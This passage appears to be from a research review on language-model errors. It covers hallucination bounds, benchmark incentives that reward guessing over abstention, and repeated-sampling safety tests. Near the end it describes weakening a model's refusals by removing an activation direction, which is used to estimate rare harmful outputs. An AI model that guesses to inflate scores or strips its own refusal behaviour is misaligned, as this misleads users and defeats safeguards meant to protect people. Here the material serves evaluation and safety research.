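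The bound is most useful where falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as they do for lunches. It gives no useful minimum for birthdays, because each right date has only 364 wrong ones, which makes 300 · F/H about 82%, and this is subtracted from just 20%. Kalai and colleagues later improved the bound and extended it to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". In that version, the corresponding term for birthdays is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. Another subtracted term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, allows for chance in a training set of N examples. With a billion examples it is also about 0.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 19% wrong. With a million examples it is about 12 points, and the minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate stays close to the share of facts that appear once, so no proof from the same assumptions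 could establish a much higher minimum.

Both versions assume that the training text is entirely true and that nothing in it helps the model to tell a missing fact from a falsehood. They therefore don't cover facts that appear often, or arithmetic and anything else that a model could derive from a rule. References to articles and books appear often, in CVs, library indexes and other publications, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, and the paper mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing cases that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may make such errors because they lack the capacity to store everything in their training text.

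Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration would not be enough to cure hallucination, though the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper might suggest otherwise. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, almost all statements absent from the training text are false, and the model has no way to identify the true ones. A model that produces such statements will therefore almost certainly produce falsehoods, whether it spreads its probability over many of them or concentrates it on a few. Only a model that never goes beyond the statements in its training text avoids this.

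This conclusion depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. Das and Srivastava's experiment adds little support, because it used very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and tested whether their outputs were plausible rather than true. It counted an output as a hallucination if it did not look like a review.

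### Telling valid statements from errors

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument beyond arbitrary facts by comparing writing statements with judging them. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, where the task is to label each statement as valid or an error. Half of the statements are true and drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are picked at random from all plausible falsehoods.

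Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model labels wrongly.
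- |V| is the number of valid statements.
- δ measures miscalibration. Statements with a model probability above 1/|E| make up some share of the model's output and some share of the source, and δ is the difference between these two shares.

In a simplified example, the calendar has only ten dates, and the source contains two equally common statements, one giving Ana's birthday and the other Ben's. The model has learned Ana's date but not Ben's. Half of its outputs give Ana's correct date. The other half give Ben one of the ten dates, with each date making up 5% of all outputs. Nine of those ten dates are wrong, so the error rate (err) is 45%.

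There are 2 valid statements and 18 errors (nine wrong dates for each person), so the cutoff is 1/18, or 5.6%. The model gives only Ana's correct date a higher probability than that, so its only mistake on the test is to label Ben's true birthday an error. That statement makes up a quarter of the test items, so err_iiv is 25%. Ana's correct date makes up half of both the model's output and the source, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 25% − 2/18 − 0, or 38.9%, somewhat below the actual error rate of 45%. With a real calendar of 365 dates, the bound is 49.7% and the actual error rate is 49.9%.

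The proof treats statements above and below the cutoff separately. Each false statement above the cutoff makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|E|. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the cutoff, the model's mistakes on the test are the true statements. They make up twice as large a share of the source as of the test, which gives the other factor of 2. In the example, half of the source is below the cutoff, and because δ is 0, half of the model's output must be below it too. True statements can fill only a little of that half, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false. If δ is above 0, the model may put up to δ less of its output below the cutoff, so the bound subtracts δ.

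The model could avoid all errors by giving only Ana's birthday. Its δ would then be 50%, and the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative. But pretraining discourages this solution because it trains the model to give a reasonable probability to all the text in the source, including statements about Ben. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying every probability above the cutoff by the same factor, then rescaling the total to 1. The size of δ equals how steeply the training loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises, changes as that factor moves away from 1. If δ were not 0, a small adjustment to the factor would reduce the loss, so a well-trained base model should have a δ close to 0.

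Charts OpenAI published for GPT-4 fit this account. The model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But the charts do not measure δ itself, because choosing among four given options is different from producing a statement.

The Is-It-Valid bound also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. Some occur because the model's design cannot represent the right rule. A model that predicts each word from only the two words before it cannot use the "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "out of her mind" and "out of his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must get at least half of them wrong. Models can also miscount letters, a task made harder because they read tokens rather than letters. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only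 one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly.

The bound is weak for questions with few possible wrong answers. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1, which cancels the rest of the bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. They also count every error equally, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with twenty invented events. Nobody can list all the plausible falsehoods on a subject, so the bound is more useful for explaining why errors occur than for predicting how many a given product will make.

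### Why guessing survives post-training

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Abstaining, by declining to answer or saying it did not know, would have been better. Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it.

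Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention scores the same as an error. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30, while the other guesses and gets 3 of them right. The model that guessed scores 73 and the model that abstained scores 70, although the first stated 27 falsehoods and the second stated none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still raise the score when the search finds nothing.

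They propose a penalty for errors, which the prompt should state. Let c be the probability that the model's answer is correct, and let an error cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if this expression is positive. Multiplying it by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, which the 2025 preprint misprints as 2.

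Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang published a later version in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It proposes an "open rubric", in which the prompt tells the model how the test will score its answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the rule as giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. This is the penalty rule on a different scale, since multiplying the penalty scores by 1 − t and then adding t gives these values. The table shows both rules for an answer with an 80% chance of being correct.

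| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Penalty rule: answering vs abstaining | Open rubric: answering vs abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 vs 0 | 0.8 vs 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 vs 0 | 0.8 vs 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 vs 0 | 0.8 vs 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 vs 0 | 0.8 vs 0.9 |

Stating the confidence threshold in the prompt matters because people disagree about how bad an error is. If a test hides its penalty for errors, a model that guesses less often scores better when the penalty is harsh and worse when it is mild. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can adapt and do well in both cases. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the threshold, since a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

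The incentive argument is weakest where it links benchmarks to training. Guessing certainly raises scores under the usual grading, but the 2025 preprint does not test how much of today's guessing exists because developers pursue those scores. Some evidence suggests that the scoring rule used in training matters. Moon cites a 2025 experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues in which training a separate model for each fixed penalty worked better at high penalties than applying a confidence threshold from outside. A single model trained to handle different penalties responded to them only weakly. Rewarding abstention can also go too far. Moon cites a 2026 finding that reinforcement learning can produce a model that always abstains.

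### Whether models follow a stated threshold

According to Moon, the four frontier models tested in the *Nature* article all abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each scored worse than a model that abstained on every question. They still answered many questions that they were too likely to get wrong.

Moon ran a more detailed test on four small open models, each at three stages of post-training, using short factual questions. With the open rubric at a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. The threshold had little effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. The 91% figure alone would make these models look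 careful, but they were mostly reacting to the wording of the prompt.

A model might ignore the threshold because it lacks an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon therefore showed the models their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The threshold still made little difference. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, used the stated probability, but with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on actual questions by only about 3 points.

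Moon then trained one of the small models to follow two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5. It should have answered more at 0.3, a more lenient threshold not used in training, but it answered only 17%. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words". Training on four thresholds made the model answer less as the threshold rose, but the same instruction still made it answer almost every question.

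Another approach is to have separate software decide whether to give the model's answer. Moon's software made the model answer every question, then asked it whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". Because these raw probabilities are unreliable, the software adjusted them using questions with known answers, and released only answers whose adjusted probability was above a threshold. It released 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The adjustment did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the result at 0.75 was worse than releasing no answers.

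These results may not hold for the largest models, which responded at least somewhat to the threshold in the *Nature* test. Moon also cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more at higher thresholds but chose poor cutoffs for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Adding the rule to a prompt is therefore unlikely to fix a model that has not learned to use it. This does not refute the open rubric, which is meant to change what developers train models to do.

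### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model could ever be free of hallucination. They support this with a proof that uses a diagonal argument. They list the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s output, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s output, and so on down the list. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one prompt. If the correct answer to each prompt must differ from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many prompts.

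*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that sample their outputs. For each model, it chooses one prompt and defines the model's most probable output as wrong and every other output as right, so the model has a real chance of error on that prompt.

The proofs are valid, but they use a ground truth constructed solely to contradict the models, so they do not establish whether models must get any real subject wrong. Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output per prompt and count every other output as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when that is not the correct output. This definition is much broader than the usual one, a plausible falsehood stated as fact.

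*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) adds two arguments that do not depend on an invented truth. The first uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong in infinitely many cases. But a model that may abstain can avoid ever stating a falsehood. It can run the program for a million steps, answer "it stops" if it does, and otherwise say "I don't know".

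The second argument is that making a model larger can never make it know everything, because a model with finite capacity cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts and needs training examples for each one. This is true, but a model that lacks a fact does not have to make one up.

Kalai and colleagues make the same reply more generally. A program could look up answers in a fixed table, such as the chemical symbol for gold, use a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, so they argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have to match their training text. This program is compatible with Das and Srivastava's result because its only new statements are sums, which follow a rule.

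The reply shows that falsehoods are not logically necessary, but its example, a lookup table with a calculator, is a poor substitute for an assistant. It is harder to say how many correct answers a useful model would have to give up to avoid falsehoods. In Moon's tests, the small models answered 35% to 61% of questions correctly when they had to answer all of them. With the outside threshold at 0.9, they lost most of those correct answers because they answered only 4% of questions, and 11% of the answers they gave were still wrong. A model whose confidence tracked its accuracy better would lose fewer correct answers, so the theorems don't determine how many must be lost.

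In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal proof but deny that it matters in practice. For example, a model that failed on every prompt longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many prompts, but no user would notice. In the notation used earlier, p(x) can be 1 for infinitely many prompts while the default failure rate is close to zero. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero.

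Suzuki and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about how the answers to different prompts are related, so in the worst case a model can rely only on prompts that its training data contained. To be enough, the data would then have to cover nearly everything people ask. Kalai and Vempala take the training data from the same source as the facts, and errors arise because any sample of that source is incomplete. Suzuki and colleagues misdescribe this result when they set it aside as concerning training data that differ from the real world. A larger sample from a fixed set of facts would eventually shrink the share of facts that appear only once. But Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data this share stays roughly constant as the collection grows, because new text keeps introducing people whom no earlier text mentioned.

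## What repeated runs of the same prompt show

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. Another model might have given the same wrong date three times, and a single run of each wouldn't reveal the difference. Repeating a prompt shows how much of a model's failure is random and how much is systematic. Two 2026 studies that repeated prompts seem to disagree. One found that errors become less consistent as tasks get harder, and the other found that failures cluster on a few inputs.

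### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is how far a model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance, which is how much its runs differ from one another. The table shows five invented runs of four multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is always B.

| Question | Answers in five runs | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
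| 1 | B B B B B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | C C C C C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B C B B D | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 4 | A C D C A | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Total | | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Error here is the share of wrong runs. On question 3, 60% of runs chose the correct answer, B, while 20% chose C and 20% chose D, so the error is 0.4. A perfect model would choose B every time, and the observed shares differ from that by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Half the sum of the squares of these differences is 0.12, which is the bias term. The remaining 0.28 is variance. Question 4 is a systematic failure, since every run is wrong, but it still has some variance because the wrong answers differ. The three birthdays were also all wrong and all different, so disagreement between runs does not mean that one of them is right.

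*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines incoherence as total variance divided by total error. In the table, incoherence is 0.6/2.4, or 25%. The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use a version based on logarithms, but the researchers found similar patterns with the version shown here.

On a pass-or-fail test, a model that fails in a share p of runs has a bias² of p², a variance of p(1 − p) and an incoherence of 1 − p. Model A from the earlier example, which always fails the same one of ten prompts, has an incoherence of 0. Model B, which fails each prompt in a tenth of runs, has an incoherence of 90%. Incoherence can rise as failures become rarer. If Model B improves until it fails in only 1% of runs, its incoherence rises to 99%.

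### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues did this work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which published a summary on its alignment blog. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software, checked by automatic tests) and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off. In one example, chosen for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected and switched between two answers with almost every run.

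Each question had at least 30 runs. On GPQA and MMLU, the runs used ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt, with three runs per set, so some of the variance on those two tests comes from changes to the prompt rather than from sampling.

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and software tasks by how many actions the models took. Incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions. But models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To account for this, the researchers also split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent, although the two halves had similar accuracy.

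This comparison holds the question constant, but it does not prove that long reasoning makes answers inconsistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. A model that is close to undecided might also reason longer and answer less consistently. Another reason for doubt is that when Hägele and colleagues used a setting to make models reason longer on GPQA, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning is a useful warning that another run may end differently, but it may not cause the difference.

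The results for model size are more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias shrank at a similar rate at every difficulty level, while variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not on the hardest MMLU questions.

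Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, from scratch to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The models read the current position as a string of digits and wrote the next step in the same form. Each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so most of their remaining error was variance. This means the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Because these runs used greedy decoding, the variance comes from the different starting points, and the experiment does not measure the effect of sampling. It does show how errors can build up over many steps.

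Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, has defended the finding on length as "extremely robust" and called the relationship between incoherence and intelligence complex. He points out that two of the three comparisons show a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. But neither of those two measures a full-sized language model on a real task. One is the optimizer experiment, and the other is a small survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence.

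The word "incoherence" caused much of the dispute. RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the researchers switched between their technical definition and the everyday meaning. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by their measure, as Sohl-Dickstein accepts. In a reply to RobertM's post, one of the researchers proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the team later revised the blog post. The revised post still suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal, which is a large extrapolation from tests with known right answers.

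### What a majority vote can repair

The split between random and systematic failure matters because a common remedy works on only one of them. The remedy is to run a prompt several times and take the most common answer. If each run is independently right 80% of the time, the chance that at least three of five are right is

10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

So voting cuts the failure rate from 20% to about 6%. But if the model always succeeds on 80% of prompts and always fails on the other 20%, the five runs agree every time and the failure rate stays at 20%. The table also shows two cases between these extremes, assuming that each question has only one possible wrong answer.

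| How often single runs are right | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time on every prompt | 80% | 94% |
| Always on half the prompts, 60% of the time on the rest | 80% | 84% |
| Always on 80% of prompts, never on the rest | 80% | 80% |
| Always on two-thirds of prompts, 40% of the time on the rest | 80% | 77% |

In the last row, voting lowers accuracy on the prompt from 40% for a single run to 32% for a majority of five. Voting makes the model's most common answer more frequent, even when that answer is wrong.

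Hägele and colleagues tested a related method on GPQA, averaging the probabilities o4-mini gave each option over up to 32 runs. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, and bias did not change. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents. An action such as deleting a folder takes effect before several runs can be compared.

### Failures that survive the vote

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied problems that models almost always solve. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They turned nine grade-school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, which gave roughly 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They counted a failure only when the most common answer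 in a set of 4 to 24 runs was wrong or tied with another answer.

The failures clustered on particular numbers. In one template, the problem is to work out how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, using one of 31 possible fractions. The fraction 2/7 accounted for 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures, compared with about 3% if failures were spread evenly. In one case the model calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures involved a ratio in which the number for cups of water was 1. Qwen would convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem did not require.

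Failures can cluster around a number even if the model usually handles that number correctly. With 16 votes, Qwen failed on 0.02% of the sugar problems. One in 15 versions has a 1 for the water, so even among those it failed only about 0.3% of the time. Gemini's failures on a template about harvesting fruit were much closer to systematic. Kim and colleagues' concentration figures for 16 votes imply that practically every failure involved multiplying 35 by 43. Only one version in 540 contains both numbers, and the overall failure rate was 0.095%, so the vote must have been wrong on about half of those versions.

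Kim and colleagues used this clustering to estimate failure rates with fewer runs. They drew versions evenly at first, noted which numbers appeared in the failures, and drew those numbers more often in the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds. Drawing the hard versions more often would inflate the failure rate, so they weighted each failure to compensate. For example, if a version was ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be under even drawing, a failure on it counted as one-tenth of a failure. For Gemini's fruit problems, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than even drawing to reach the same precision. Most of the other reductions were less than tenfold.

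The estimates also show differences between models that a normal test would rate as equal. With 16 votes, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate on a template about the length of a fish, but Qwen's failure rate was 0.061%, compared with 0.033% for Gemini and 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b.

Kim and colleagues conclude that failures are "systematic, not random", but their voting rule removes many random failures before they count anything. Their own figures show how many more disappear as the number of votes grows:

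| Model and problem | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sugar and water | 0.295% | 0.074% | 0.020% |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.870% | 0.127% | 0.095% |
| Qwen, rolling dice | 12.5% | 9.1% | 7.2% |

Increasing the number of votes from 4 to 16 removed 93% of Qwen's failures on the sugar problems but only 42% on the dice problems. Part of each drop may come from the rule for ties, since ties are more likely with few votes. Even so, many failures on the sugar problems were evidently random. Someone who asks a question once faces the failure rate of a single run, which Kim and colleagues do not report. They acknowledge that single-run failures are less concentrated and that their method may work less well on them.

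### Whether the two results conflict

Hägele and colleagues measured how single runs vary, while Kim and colleagues measured the errors that remain after a vote on easy problems. Hägele and colleagues found the least consistent errors on hard questions that need long reasoning. On easy questions, they found that errors became more consistent as models grew, which fits with failures on nearly solved tasks clustering on particular inputs. A direct test would calculate incoherence for single runs of Kim and colleagues' problems.

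A third study supports this reading. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models short trivia and science questions 16 times each, once with greedy decoding and 15 times at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors in total, but asking it again is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

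Tan and colleagues also tested a method that flags an answer as suspect when repeated answers differ in meaning. They measured how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 82–92% on inconsistent errors but only 36–54% on self-consistent errors. Asking a different model is more promising. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

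### Repeating requests that a model should refuse

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tests safety by running each prompt many times at several sampling temperatures. The method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), resembles the engineering practice of heating or shaking equipment to expose its faults sooner. APST treats each run as an independent trial, like the toss of a weighted coin.

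Broadwater used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each prompt had 100 runs at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, and a judge model classified the outputs. The prompts are plainly worded harmful requests, so the results do not belong in a default failure rate. Broadwater gives the most detail for two of the models at temperature 0:

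| Measure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score from 3 runs per prompt (1 is best) | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Harmful outputs, 100 runs per prompt | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful outputs or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful outputs, no clear refusal or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B does better than Gemma on every measure. Gemma's failure rate is between 2.5 and 11 times as high, depending on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, which is useless but seldom dangerous. A second APST paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that several models changed rank under repeated sampling, but it does not give the two rankings, so readers cannot check this.

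Broadwater presents the contrast between the three-run scores and the 100-run failure rates as evidence that short tests hide risk. But extra runs make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The safety score gives 1 point for a safe output, half a point for one without a clear refusal and 0 for anything else, so the 100-run results would give Gemma about 0.876 and GPT-OSS-20B about 0.924. The short test had 270 runs per model, so chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps between these scores and the three-run scores. The two tests probably differed in some other way, such as how outputs were judged.

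Repeated runs help find prompts that fail only occasionally. If a prompt fails in 5% of runs, three runs will miss the problem 86% of the time, and 100 runs will miss it less than 1% of the time. In Broadwater's tests, every model failed at least once on more prompts when each prompt was run more times.

The two papers also differ on temperature. The second reports that failures increased with temperature under repeated sampling. In the first, which gives estimates with error margins, failure rates changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8 for three of the models, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to 3%. That model produced gibberish in 6.1% of runs at temperature 0, and some of this may be the looping that greedy decoding can cause.

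Treating runs as independent trials can also make an average look more certain than it is. Gemma's 19.5% comes from 9,000 runs but only 90 prompts. If its failures were entirely systematic, the other 99 runs of each prompt would add nothing, and the margin of error for similar prompts would be about 8 percentage points either way. The second paper's three-run test suggests that many failures were systematic, since 82% of model-prompt pairs had no failures and several prompts failed all three times. A tester could instead use the 9,000 runs to try 3,000 prompts three times each, which would estimate the average better and still reveal many of the prompts on which runs disagree.

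## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Running 3,000 prompts three times each would reveal many random failures, but it would almost certainly miss one that occurs once in a million runs. A failure that rare still matters to a large service. If a model fails on one query in a million and answers a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is

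1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.632

or about 63%, because some days have two or more failures and others have none. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At one failure in a million, that would mean about 2,500 failures a day.

### What a limited test can rule out

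If a share r of n independent runs fail, the standard error of r is

√(r(1 − r)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every test score. With 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the measured failure rate is 2% and the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 1.1% to 2.9%.

When no run fails, this formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. It is better to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A model with failure rate r gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test with no failures in 1,000 runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate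 of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day at a million queries a day. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more runs than ruling it out. The standard error as a share of the rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, getting 100 failures takes about 100 million runs.

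These calculations assume that each run uses a new prompt drawn from the population of interest. Running one prompt 1,000 times without a failure puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on that prompt's failure probability, but gives no such bound for any other prompt. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do, so the default failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who runs 1,000 prompts once each has a 63% chance of including a failing prompt, compared with 1% for a tester who runs ten prompts 100 times each.

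Miller gives the general rule. With m prompts and K runs of each,

variance of the average = (V_between + V_within/K) / m

where V_between is the variance of p(x) from prompt to prompt and V_within is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. More repeats reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. In Miller's example, p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second run of each prompt cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

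Closely related prompts also partly repeat each other. DROP, a reading test, has several questions on each passage. When Miller accounted for this overlap in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave.

### Sampling from a model altered to fail

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a rare failure without waiting for it. Testers make failures common, then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate the failure probability of a single prompt. They make an altered copy of the model that fails more often and run the prompt on the copy. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write the same output:

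p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

- y₁ to yₙ are the outputs of the copy.
- h(y) is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not.
- P(y) is the probability that the original model writes y, and Q(y) is the probability that the copy does.

Each of these probabilities is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens, so anyone with access to both models can calculate it. In an invented example, a prompt has only three possible outputs:

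| Output | Original model, P | Altered copy, Q | Weight, P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reply | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Harmful reply A | 0.008% | 30% | 0.000267 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |

The true failure probability is 0.01%, so 100 runs of the original model would have a 99% chance of containing no failures. Suppose 100 runs of the copy produce reply A 33 times and reply B 17 times. The estimate is then (33 × 0.000267 + 17 × 0.0001)/100, or 0.0105%, which is close to the true value.

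The method works badly if the copy fails in different ways from the original. If the copy wrote reply B in only 0.1% of runs, the weight of B would be 0.02. About 90% of 100-run tests would contain no B and give an estimate of around 0.008%. A test with one B would give about 0.028%. The estimates would still be right on average, but most would be too low and a few far too high.

Angell and colleagues make the copy by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token. They average the activations over a set of harmful requests and, separately, over a set of harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities, or use the copy to generate the opening and the original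 to generate the rest. They choose among such settings by testing them on a tenth of the prompts.

Kim and colleagues applied the same kind of reweighting to the choice of prompts, while Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and reweighted the outputs.

### What repeated sampling found

In the main test, Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without any jailbreak. They ran each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, and a judge model scored the outputs. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful output.

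| Model | Greedy decoding, one run | Temperature 1, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
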